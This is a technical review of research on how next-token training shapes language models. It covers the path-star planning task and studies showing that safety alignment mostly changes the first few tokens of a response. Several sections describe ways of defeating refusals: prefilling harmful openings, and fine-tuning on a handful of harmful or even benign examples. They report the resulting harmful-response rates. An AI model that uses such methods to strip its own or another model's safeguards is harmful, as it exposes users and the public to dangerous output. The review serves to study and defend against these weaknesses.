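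However, if key tokens make up a fixed share of the response, the collapse in accuracy is only delayed. At 10,000 tokens with 900 key tokens, accuracy is down to 0.005%. The decline is slower than exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the response. Arbuzov and colleagues think it does, because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions. If that number stops growing and the other tokens become almost certain, accuracy stops falling. They acknowledge that this is a hypothesis, since nobody has measured the number of key tokens and both error rates on the same benchmark. Also, a token that depends on distant context doesn't necessarily determine whether the answer is right. The resampling experiments of Bigelow and colleagues are closer to a test of the theory, because they measured how individual tokens affect the final answer.

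Better evidence against steady decay comes from majority voting, where a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points from voting on a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Voting can only help if the wrong answers contain different errors. It does little when the model lacks a fact, because then every answer tends to contain the same error.

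In their reply to LeCun, they expect the tokens after a wrong key token to agree with it, giving a response that is fluent but wrong. This persistence makes errors cluster, as in the example with blocks. For a given number of wrong tokens, more responses are then free of errors, but the responses that go wrong contain more of them.

Bachmann and Nagarajan make a different objection, which is that the formula assumes training produces an accurate next-token predictor. With such a predictor, an outside program that checks the model's steps and backtracks could still get a correct answer from it, even where errors compound. They designed a task in which training fails to produce one.

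### The path-star task

In a path-star graph, several arms lead out from a start node, and none of them branch. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, then names the start node and a goal, which lies at the end of one arm. The model must write the nodes from start to goal. For example, suppose node 5 is the start and the arms are 5–12–30–8, 5–41–7–19 and 5–3–26–44. If the goal is 19, the correct response is 5, 41, 7, 19.

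Under teacher forcing, the model has 41 in its input when it predicts the next node. It only needs to find the connection that leads on from 41 and copy the other end, which is 7. It can find 19 the same way. The model needs the goal only to choose 41 over 12 and 3. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this copying the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

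The task is easy to solve by working backward from the goal. Only node 7 leads to 19, and only node 41 leads to 7. A model that traced the arm back this way before writing anything would always choose correctly.

They trained three models on 200,000 graphs of each shape: a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. On graphs with up to ten arms, all three learned the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking an arm at random. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 Large on new graphs. The number of nodes in each arm includes the start.

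| Training method | 2 arms, 5 nodes | 2 arms, 20 nodes | 5 arms, 5 nodes | 10 arms, 5 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 48.9% | 49.2% | 19.4% | 10.3% |
| Teacher forcing, first choice only | 50.2% | 50.4% | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| True prefix hidden | 99.9% | 0% | 99.0% | 97.8% |
| Path written backwards | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

To check that the models were copying, Bachmann and Nagarajan wrote a random neighbour of the start node as the first step and let the models continue. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed that neighbour's arm to its end in 96% to 100% of cases. This is an extreme form of persistence, because the goal is still in the prompt but no longer affects what the model writes. Errors hardly compounded, though, and the small transformer almost always completed even 40-node paths when the first step was correct.

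The control that hides the prefix replaces every response node in the training input with the same meaningless token, so the model must predict the whole path from the graph alone, without earlier nodes to copy from. GPT-2 Large learned most of the graphs this way, starting with the nodes nearest the goal, but it failed on graphs with 20-node arms. The small transformer succeeded only on the simplest graph, and Mamba failed on all of them.

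These results suggest why the first choice is so hard to learn. To make it, the network must trace the arm back from the goal through several lookups, and a mistake in any of them leads to a wrong node. With ten candidate operations for each of four lookups, for example, there are 10,000 combinations, and only one improves the prediction. When the prefix is hidden, the later nodes provide intermediate targets. Predicting the node before the goal takes one lookup, the node before that takes two, and so on. Under teacher forcing, the model can predict these nodes by copying, so predicting them doesn't train it to trace the arm back.

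### Disputes about the diagnosis

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduces the failure with two million training examples but disputes that teacher forcing is the whole cause. In the row for the first choice alone, the model has no later nodes to copy and still fails, so copying cannot be the direct cause. Bachmann and Nagarajan agree, and say that copying does harm only by using up the supervision that the later nodes would have provided. Frydenlund asks why the model can't learn from the goal alone.

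The format of the prompt is part of the answer. Frydenlund used teacher forcing to train small transformers on graphs with two to five arms, with eleven runs in each setting. Every run succeeded when the prompt named the start and goal before the graph instead of after it and also listed each arm's connections together and in order. When only the connections were ordered, all runs succeeded on two arms but only 9% on five. When only the start and goal were moved, no run succeeded. In this kind of network, a token can draw only on tokens before it, so when the goal comes last, the network has to process the whole graph without information about which arm leads to the goal. Shuffling the connections also forces it to piece the arms together internally. A network that let prompt tokens draw on later ones too still failed on shuffled graphs.

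A model trained with teacher forcing can still learn the first choice, but it has to do so from a single prediction per example. That is enough only when the graph is easy to read.

*The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the order of prediction. The chain rule can split the probability of a text in any order, but next-token training uses only one, from left to right. Kitouni and colleagues tested a method that hides a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and predicts them from the rest. On the task of writing a path through a graph with two arms, this method reached 100% accuracy and next-token training reached 50%. Adding reversed copies of the training sequences left next-token training at 49%; a model that can write the path backwards still has to choose the first node when it writes forwards.

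Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models and say they don't know whether this failure occurs in everyday writing. They did find a milder version in three-digit addition, which a small transformer learned from fewer examples when the earlier digits of the answer were hidden. For tasks of this kind, they suggest training on written reasoning that comes before the answer. If the reasoning traces the path back from the goal, the model can copy the first node of the answer from it.

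The path-star task shows that the first token of a response can be the most important one and the least learned. With five arms of five nodes, a model that sees the true prefix gets the first node after the start right 20% of the time and the other three right every time, so 80% of its tokens are correct but only 20% of its paths. Longer arms would raise the token accuracy without changing the path accuracy. The three later nodes, which the model copies, also stop contributing to training once the model is nearly certain of them, as many later tokens do in alignment training.

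## How far into a response safety training reaches

Counting refusals shows whether safety training worked on ordinary requests, but not how much of the response it changed. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compares base and aligned models at each token position and finds that they differ most in the first few tokens, a pattern it calls shallow safety alignment. The paper won one of three Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR 2025.

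### Base models with a refusal opening

Qi and colleagues studied the base version and the developer's aligned version of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. The aligned models start their refusals with a few fixed phrases. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, Llama's responses started with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's started with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

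The experiment prefilled such phrases in the base models' responses and let the models continue. GPT-4 then rated each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The harmful-response rate is the share of responses rated 5, so a partly harmful response can still count as safe.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
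| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The aligned versions, given no opening, had rates of 0% for Llama and 2.1% for Gemma. A five-word opening therefore made the base models about as safe as the aligned ones on this test. Extending an opening lowered the rate further, which fits the idea that each token is evidence about the kind of text. Many kinds of text begin with an apology, but few besides refusals begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

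The base models had already learned to keep refusing once a response opened with a refusal. Alignment training could therefore bring the harmful-response rate close to zero just by making refusal openings more likely. The experiment shows that this is possible, but not that it is what alignment training does.

### Comparing predictions at each position

To test whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared the models' predictions along harmful answers. They obtained an answer to each of the 330 requests from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. For position k of an answer y to a request x, they computed

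KL( p_aligned(· | x, y₁, … yₖ₋₁) ‖ p_base(· | x, y₁, … yₖ₋₁) )

and averaged the result over the requests. At the first position, both models see only the request. The aligned model gives most of its probability to the start of a refusal and the base model does not, so the divergence is large. At the twentieth position, both models also see nineteen tokens of a harmful answer, and the divergence shows whether alignment training changed what the model does in that situation.

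Suppose the base model gives a probability of 0.001 to words that would break off the answer. If the aligned model gives them 0.5, the KL divergence is at least 2.76. If it gives them 0.01 and otherwise predicts like the base model, the divergence is only 0.014. In both model families, the measured divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Consistent with this, the aligned models often continued a harmful answer when the experimenters supplied its beginning, and their harmful-response rate rose from near zero to over half as the supplied text grew longer.

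Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found a similar decline in Llama-3.1-8B, from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at late ones. Lyu and colleagues define shallow alignment more strictly, requiring the aligned model to be almost identical to its base model beyond some position. Llama-3.1-8B's late value is too far above zero to meet that definition, so in practice shallowness is a matter of degree.

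The later positions differ less per token but more in total. Five positions at 1.8 total 9, while a hundred at 0.5 total 50. On these figures, Qi and colleagues' conclusion that most of the KL "budget" goes to the first few tokens holds only per token. However, much of the later difference may have little to do with safety. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens the base model favours more than the aligned model does are mainly punctuation, formatting and common words. A change in punctuation adds to KL divergence in the same way as a change in willingness to help.

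### How quickly further training removes refusals

Qi and colleagues also undid the safety training of the aligned Llama-2-7B by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The loss and the gradient were largest at the first few tokens, where the aligned model would probably have begun a refusal instead. Loss rises as a token's probability falls, so a token with probability 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, ten times that of a token with probability 0.5.

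| Fine-tuning steps | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

The KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original was again largest at the start of the response. Six fine-tuning steps are unlikely to have taught the model much about the subjects of the requests. More plausibly, they removed its tendency to begin with a refusal, and the model then continued using what it had already learned.

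Harmless training data had a similar but weaker effect. After ten steps of training on summaries of conversations, the harmful-response rate was 22.1%, and after more than 600 steps it was 25.5%. When the task was to turn questions into database queries, the rate was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end. In both cases, the first ten steps caused more than 85% of the increase.

Qi and colleagues suggest that this happens because the aligned model is likely to open its replies to ordinary requests with a friendly phrase, while these datasets go straight to the answer. Training therefore makes large corrections to the first tokens, which may also disrupt refusals. A comparison in their appendix supports this explanation. When they began with very small steps and increased the step size over the first ten, the final rate fell from 23.4% to 3.8% for summaries and from 15.4% to 3.3% for database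 queries, and the model learned both tasks just as well. With the harmful examples, the gentler start made almost no difference (89.4% against 88.9%).

A training objective that keeps the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values prevents most of the damage. This is stronger evidence that alignment is shallow than a large loss at the start, which doesn't show it by itself because the first tokens of almost any response are hard to predict.

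### Why the training data contain so few recoveries

Qi and colleagues attribute the shallow reach of safety training to SFT and RLHF data, which contain almost no responses that start to comply and then refuse. People don't write such examples because they would read unnaturally. During RLHF, a model that already refuses from the first word produces almost nothing that can be penalized.

In the constructed example with two branches, a model gains little from learning to recover once nearly all its responses start with a refusal. In the base model, 70% of responses start without refusing. If the chance that such a response ends as a refusal rose from 0.02 to 0.966, the overall refusal rate would rise by 66 percentage points. After training has made 99% of responses start with a refusal, the same improvement would add less than one point.

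Huang, Chen and Dong prove a general version of this in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026). When training slightly changes the prediction after some prefix, the effect on the overall share of aligned responses is proportional to the probability that the model writes that prefix. They relate this to shallow alignment by noting that shorter prefixes are usually more probable. But the probabilities of all prefixes of a given length add up to one, so late positions as a whole carry as much weight as early ones. Prefixes carry little weight when the model seldom writes them, and for an aligned model these include nearly all beginnings of harmful answers.

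SFT data contain plenty of tokens from the later parts of refusals, so rarity cannot explain why these tokens change so little. Lyu and colleagues address this case with a proof about tokens the base model already predicts confidently.

### Superficial alignment

The idea that alignment changes little predates these measurements and applies to more than safety. *LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities from next-token training on general text, and that alignment teaches it which format to use when responding to users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. The LIMA dataset has 1,000 examples, with varied prompts but a uniform response style.

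In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested the hypothesis on individual tokens. They had an aligned model answer 1,000 requests by greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and prefix and checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's token. For Llama-2-7B, that token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models gave similar results. The tokens the base model ranked lower were mostly words that set a response's style, such as "However" and "Here", or words used in refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Most words that carried information came from positions where the models agreed.

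These differences also shrank as the response went on. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five, and near the end the base model gave it a probability close to one. The curve for harmful answers looks similar, but there late agreement means that the aligned model continues a harmful answer as its base model would. Lin and colleagues compared the models along the aligned model's own responses, so in their results late agreement means that a base model can continue a helpful answer once it has the beginning.

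A small share of changed tokens can still have a large effect. In a 200-token response, 7.8% is about sixteen tokens, and Bigelow and colleagues showed that a single token can redirect an answer. But Lin and colleagues found that a prompt with a few well-chosen examples could bring some base models to the level of aligned ones without further training.

Other results limit the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that Llama-3-8B did much better on a specific task, such as school mathematics, after training on 1,000 examples of that task than after training on the LIMA data, so a model can learn more than a general style at this stage. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, isolated the part of alignment that only adjusts the final choice of tokens. This part accounted for much of the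 effect on safety and toxic language, but tasks that needed reasoning or understanding context depended on deeper changes.

The disagreement arises partly because the word "superficial" is vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) replaces it with a measure, the length of the program needed to make a model perform well on a task. In tests on SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B, post-training made the required program much shorter. On this account, a base model may already have an ability that is hard to bring out, and post-training makes it easier to reach.

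Superficial alignment is a claim about what training teaches, while shallow alignment is a claim about where in a response the effects of training appear. Training a model to use British spelling would be superficial but would affect the whole response. In the path-star task, the difficult planning all goes into choosing the first node after the start, so training a model to do that planning would be shallow but not superficial.

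### Preferences that show early

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) asked how much of a response preference training needs. They cut the preferred and rejected responses in several datasets to a fixed share of their length and trained reward models on what was left. They then measured how often each reward model scored the better response higher on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons.

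| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Half of each response was about as useful as the whole. The SHP results suggest that this isn't limited to text written by language models. DPO gave a similar result. Training on full responses raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate against a fixed opponent from 21.5% to 24.9%, and training on the first halves raised it to 25.2%. Training on only the first quarter gave no gain.

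With the Skywork data, cutting the responses in half lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 80.7% to 73.2%, but better results on reasoning offset this loss in the average. Half a response can be hundreds of tokens long, so these results don't show that the first few tokens are enough. The longer of two responses also stays longer when both are cut in half, which preserves a cue that can sway judgments of quality.

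Safety preferences seem to show earlier in a response than others. With only the first quarter of each Skywork response, accuracy fell by two points on safety comparisons and by 21 on ordinary chat. Safety accuracy also fell less than chat accuracy with RLHFlow and SHP, but not with UltraFeedback. A refusal usually differs from a harmful answer in its first sentence, while a helpful answer may go wrong at any point.

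The same study measured KL divergence between a Llama-3 model trained with DPO and its earlier SFT-only version. On ordinary instructions, the divergence was high at the start of the response and then fell. This comparison isolates the effect of preference training, whereas comparisons with base models also include the effect of SFT. In another test, the DPO model wrote the first tokens and the SFT model wrote the rest. For a given divergence from the SFT model, this earned more reward than blending the two models' predictions at every token.

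### Newer models and different designs

Later work suggests that the divergence is largest where the model decides what kind of response to give, which may not be at the beginning. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment before deciding whether to answer. The divergence between the aligned and unaligned versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that states the decision, and then faded. *A2D* (2025) studied diffusion language models, which start from blank positions and can fill them in different orders. On harmful answers to 150 requests, aligned models differed from their base models mainly in the early steps, whichever order they used. Shallow alignment therefore does not require strict left-to-right writing.

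*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that after safety training that works through a model's written reasoning, the divergence on safety prompts stayed high throughout the response instead of declining as usual. On general prompts, it stayed very low. This shows that training can change later predictions, but only a test with a harmful beginning can show whether the model would recover from one.

Base models have changed too, which complicates every comparison with them. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, found that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and chat models 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless ones. In the comments, a co-author adds that the older base model Pythia-12B refused 13% of harmful requests, but refused all of them when the prompt introduced it as a helpful and polite assistant. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested three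 newer base models on 200 harmful requests; Ministral refused 29.5%, Llama-3.1-8B 47.5% and Qwen 97.5%. One possible reason is that developers now include safety examples in the first stage of training. If a base model already refuses, it can diverge little from the aligned version even at the first token, and comparing the two misses any safety the model learned earlier.

Most of the evidence comes from small open models. The profiles from Qi, Panda and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, Bach and colleagues, and Qi, Qiu and colleagues all come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Measuring KL divergence requires the full next-token predictions of both the base model and the aligned one. Outsiders don't have these for leading commercial models, so they can only test behaviour, where the developer allows prefilling. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) did this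 with Claude Sonnet 4 as well as open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families. Refusals generally became rarer as the harmful prefill grew longer, though Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing after longer prefills than most. The test looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so it may have missed models that stopped complying without using one.

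## Why confident continuations receive small updates

Refusals in the training data are often hundreds of tokens long, and the loss counts every token. Yet safety training changes a model's predictions mostly at the first few tokens. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the base model's confidence. Once a response begins with "I cannot fulfill", a base model already predicts much of what follows, so training has little error left to correct.

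### How confidence shrinks a gradient

The gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the logits, the scores that go into the softmax, is each token's probability, minus one for the true token. With three tokens at probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first one true, the gradient is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Its size, the square root of the sum of squares, is 0.62. A training step moves the logits in the opposite direction, raising the first and lowering the others.

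If the true token has probability p, the size is close to 1 − p when many tokens share the remaining probability, and √2 · (1 − p) when one other token has all of it. The values in the table are calculated from these two limits, not measured in any of the papers.

| Probability of the true token | Size of the gradient on the scores |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 to 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 to 0.14 |
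| 0.99 | 0.010 to 0.014 |

If a base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 2% and a later token 99%, the first token's gradient is about a hundred times as large as the later token's.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, prove the same two limits for reinforcement learning and extend them back through the layers of the network. Their version multiplies both limits by constants for how much each layer can stretch or shrink a gradient, and by a weight for how well the response did. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles and sorted the tokens it wrote into four groups by probability. The gradient over all the model's parameters was roughly proportional to 1 − p, so the relation holds for the parameters as well as the scores.

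### The theorem

Lyu and colleagues call their assumption autoregressive consistency. It states that for every ε > 0 there is a position c in the response after which the base model p₀ is nearly certain of each token:

p₀(yₜ | x, y₁, … yₜ₋₁) > 1 − ε for all t > c

They assume this for both the refusals and the harmful responses in the alignment data. They give program code as an example of text that becomes this predictable. Since every response ends somewhere, the condition is trivially true if c is the last position. The assumption is therefore meaningful only if c is a few tokens and ε is small.

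Their first result concerns how strongly a prediction reacts when the scores change. The softmax Jacobian, written A here, is a table of these reactions. Its entry for tokens i and j is the change in the probability of one per unit change in the score of the other, which is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) when i and j are the same token and −pᵢpⱼ when they differ. The eigenvalues of this matrix all lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of their squares, which equals the squared size of the matrix, is at most their plain sum. That sum is 1 − Σpᵢ². If one token has a probability above 1 − ε, then

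‖A‖² ≤ 1 − Σpᵢ² ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)² < 2ε

A nearly certain prediction is hard to change. Lowering the true token's score by one unit relative to the others takes its probability from 0.99 to 0.97, but from 0.5 to 0.27. The bound is looser than it needs to be. For ε = 0.01, it limits the size of A to 0.14, but the size of such a matrix also cannot exceed the sum of its eigenvalues, which gives a limit of 2ε, or 0.02.

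For the second step, Lyu and colleagues assume that the sensitivity of the scores to the parameters never exceeds a constant C. By the chain rule, the gradient of a late prediction is then smaller than C√(2ε). In SFT, each token contributes the gradient of its log-probability, which is the gradient of its probability divided by that probability. A late token therefore contributes less than C√(2ε)/(1 − ε). In DPO, the gradient is the difference between two sums of such terms, one for the refusal and one for the harmful response, multiplied by a factor that is the same for every token, so the same limit applies to each late term.

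So confidence has two effects. Late tokens contribute little to each update, and their predictions react little to updates that other tokens cause.

The remaining step covers a whole training run. After one update, the late predictions are slightly less certain, but they still exceed 1 − ε for a slightly larger ε, and the argument can start again from there. If the parameters move a distance s in one step, the update rule is

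new ε = ε + C · √(2ε) · s + (B/2) · s²

where B limits how fast the gradient of a prediction can itself change. Let α be the larger of C/√2 and √(B/2). Then √ε grows by at most α times the distance travelled. Starting from ε = 0.01, it is at most 0.04 after a distance of 0.1/α and 0.16 after 0.3/α. The theorem concludes that if the learning rate is low enough, every late prediction ends up within a chosen tolerance of the base model's. Alignment is then shallow in the strict sense that Lyu and colleagues define.

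### How confident base models are

To check the assumption, Lyu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful response, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each actual next token. For both kinds of response, the average rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5, far below the near-certainty that the theorem requires.

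They reply that 0.5 is already high for one exact token in open-ended text, where many wordings would work equally well. They call the measurement a "soft empirical analogue" of the assumption and say that it does not verify the idealized version. This is a fair description of how the models behave, since a model can be sure that it is refusing but unsure which words it will use. But next-token training scores the exact token. Because both limits in the table are proportional to 1 − p, an average probability of 0.5 means an average gradient size between 0.50 and 0.71, however much the individual tokens vary. The first refusal token, at 2%, then has about twice the gradient of an average late token instead of a hundred times. At ε = 0.5, the bound on the Jacobian becomes 1, which holds for every probability distribution and so no longer distinguishes confident ones.

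The soft version could still matter for safety, because if late uncertainty is mostly about wording, then late gradients mostly shift probability between equally safe phrases. Training would then change the style of the later tokens more than the model's willingness to help. Lyu and colleagues do not separate these two effects.

The texts may also have been easier to predict than usual because language models wrote them. Qi and colleagues, who built the dataset, had Llama-2-7B-Chat write the refusals and a version of that model without its safety training write the harmful responses. Llama-2-7B-Chat was made from one of the two base models in the test. Human-written refusals might get lower probabilities.

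*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) provides independent evidence for the soft version. It measures a branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token. A value of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. In Llama-3-70B and its aligned version, the factor usually fell as the response went on, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. Replacing the prefix with random tokens made the factor jump, but it fell again as the model continued. This suggests that models become more certain just by continuing their own text.

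In another test, a small aligned model supplied a single word whenever the large base model had no probable next word. Most of these words came early in the response, and the base model's branching factor dropped after them. This supports the premise that a few tokens can lead a base model into text it can easily predict. But an unexpected event in the middle of a task, such as one that made part of a plan impossible, raised the branching factor again, so in practice there may be no position after which every token is predictable.

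### Whether the early tokens dominate

Even small gradients add up over a long response. Qi and colleagues quote a 325-token refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The next table, also a worked calculation, compares five early tokens with the 320 that follow, using the lower limit for each gradient. The gradients' sizes add if they all point the same way, but if their directions are unrelated, the total grows only with the square root of their number.

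| | 5 early tokens at 0.02 | 320 late tokens at 0.5 | 320 late tokens at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 4.9 | 160 | 3.2 |
| Unrelated directions | 2.2 | 8.9 | 0.18 |

At the measured probabilities, the late tokens outweigh the early ones in both rows. Even at 0.99, they nearly match the early ones if their updates all point the same way. The proof doesn't rule out the late tokens outweighing the early ones, because its upper limit on the late total grows with the number of late tokens. For 320 tokens and ε = 0.01, that limit is about 46C, while a single early token contributes at most about 1.4C. Lyu and colleagues state that the early tokens dominate the gradient, but they prove only an upper limit for the late tokens and no lower limit for the early ones.

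Early tokens might also dominate because of repetition, which the proof doesn't cover. Refusals to different requests tend to open with the same few phrases, so their early gradients should be similar across examples, while the later text varies with the subject. Suppose the early gradients all point in the same direction and the late ones are unrelated. Over 256 examples, the early total is then 2.2 × 256, or about 560, and the late total is 8.9 × √256, or about 140. Repetition would explain shallow alignment as much as confidence does. The effect would be temporary, because once the opening tokens reach a probability of 0.99, their gradients are as small as those of any other confidently predicted token, and further training would act mainly on the rest of the response.

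These papers do not yet test any of this directly. Lyu and colleagues do not report gradient sizes by position. Qi and colleagues measured large gradients at early positions, but they did so while retraining a model that was already aligned. A base model learning to refuse starts with far less confident predictions for its opening tokens.

The limit on the learning rate also restricts how far the parameters can travel in total, and therefore how much any prediction can change, including the early ones. If ε = 0.01 at the start and late predictions may change by 0.1, the parameters can travel at most 0.23/α. No eigenvalue of a softmax Jacobian exceeds 0.5, so if the constant C also holds at early positions, no early probability can change by more than about 0.16. That is much too little to raise the probability of a refusing start from 0.3 to 0.99, as in the constructed example with two branches.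 For alignment to succeed under the theorem's conditions, the early scores would have to be several times as sensitive to the parameters as the late ones, and nothing in the theorem implies that they are. Lyu and colleagues assume that the model learns the early tokens and prove only that the late predictions change little.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so late predictions may stay close to the base model's at much higher learning rates. The theorem also describes plain gradient descent, while Lyu and colleagues and Qi and colleagues used AdamW. This common optimizer rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a small gradient does not necessarily produce a small step.

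Yang, Luo and colleagues tested how much confident predictions change when the update comes from other tokens. When they trained only on tokens with a probability below 0.25, tokens above 0.75 changed more than when they trained only on tokens above 0.75. In ordinary training steps, slightly fewer than half of the confident tokens in well-rewarded responses became more probable, although the reward should have made all of them more probable. Giving less weight to improbable tokens improved the puzzle results of a 3-billion-parameter model by 35.9%. Confident predictions can therefore change even when their own gradients are small, because all tokens share the same parameters. However, the study used puzzle solutions and grouped tokens by probability, not position.

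The safety risk comes from what a model predicts after a harmful beginning. Qi and colleagues attribute the small updates to these predictions to the lack of harmful beginnings in ordinary SFT data. That lack could leave the predictions almost unchanged even if the base model were unsure of every late token. The way KL divergence varies along harmful answers fits both this explanation and the one based on confidence. DPO separates the two better, because its data include harmful responses and its loss lowers their probability at every position. A harmful token with probability 0.99 has a gradient of only about 0.01, but the gradient grows as the probability falls, and is at least 0.5 when the probability reaches 0.5. Confidence would therefore delay the unlearning of harmful continuations, and would prevent it only if training ended too early.

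### An explanation from position alone

Bach and colleagues also attribute shallow alignment to weak gradients on later tokens, but they explain the weakness differently. They argue that early tokens receive a strong training signal because their chains of dependency are short, while the signal for later tokens weakens as it passes through a longer context. They add that early tokens influence all later predictions, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from many loss terms, whereas a late token contributes only to its own loss term.

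The first part of this argument doesn't hold under teacher forcing. Each position has its own loss, and in a transformer, a prediction passes through the same number of layers at position 300 as at position 3, so its error has an equally short path back to the parameters. A longer context adds paths through attention to earlier tokens, but it doesn't remove the direct one.

Errors on later tokens send gradients back through the network's processing of earlier tokens. But the network uses the same parameters at every position, so early tokens have no separate parameters that could receive larger updates. These extra gradients train the network to process early tokens in a way that helps predict later ones. They don't train it to write a different first token, because the training text supplies the true first token regardless of what the model would have written.

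Results from ordinary training are also evidence against the idea that the training signal generally weakens with position. Base models learn from the same kind of loss, yet Lyu and colleagues found that these models predict later response tokens better than the first ones. In the path-star task, models learned the later nodes perfectly and failed only on the first choice. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, the conference version of the paper by Bach and colleagues, defines a measure of gradient size at each position but reports no values for it.

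The main measurement is the number of base-favoured tokens, which are tokens that the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. The base model was Llama-3.1-8B, and the aligned model was the aligned version of the slightly older Llama-3-8B. After harmful requests with a harmful beginning, there were about 45 such tokens at the first three positions and about 35 from position 15 on. For harmless requests, the counts were about 30 and 25. The most frequent base-favoured token was the end-of-text marker.

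Complete learning would also produce these tokens, which Bach and colleagues read as signs of incomplete learning. Probabilities add up to one, so when training makes a refusal more likely, it makes other tokens less likely, and the base model then gives those tokens a higher probability than the trained model does. The counts were highest at the start of the response, where alignment had changed the model most. They also rose after the proposed remedy, and Bach and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the remedy works.

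Their decoding test is more informative. At each step, they lowered the scores of the base-favoured tokens in proportion to the gap between the base and aligned models' scores. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the first four tokens of a harmful response prefilled, this reduced the harmful-response rate from 47.5% to 0.2%. Eight of nine general benchmarks changed by 1.2 points or less, and the ninth, a test on toxic language, fell by 4.7. Since the method only magnifies existing differences between the two models, the aligned model must have kept some tendency to refuse after the harmful beginning, though one too weak to prevail by itself. This fits partial learning better than the view that the aligned model's late predictions are identical to the base model's. However, they prefilled only four tokens, so the model could still recover at positions where safety training is known to have had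 an effect. The result also doesn't show whether weak gradients caused the weakness.

The remedy builds the same idea into training, so that the base model no longer has to run alongside the aligned one. The model learns to imitate a teacher whose scores are 1.2 times the aligned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's, which exaggerates the difference between them by a fifth. A second loss term penalizes large scores for the base model's top 100 tokens at each position in 330 harmful answers. The training data also includes mathematics problems, to preserve the model's other abilities. Bach and colleagues then prefilled longer harmful openings for 384 requests from a different dataset.

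| Model | Harmful-response rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Scores on five general benchmarks changed by no more than about one point. In the Qwen-3 model, the number of safe responses that included explicit reasoning about safety rose from 9 to 196.

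These gains do not show why alignment was shallow. The remedy trains the model on positions inside harmful answers, which ordinary safety data leave out, so it should help whether the problem was weak gradients or missing examples. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Bach and colleagues also tested a simpler method from Qi and colleagues, which adds examples of refusals that follow harmful beginnings. It reached 0.8%, almost the same result as the remedy, without using base-favoured tokens.

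## Why a reward settled early leaves later tokens untrained

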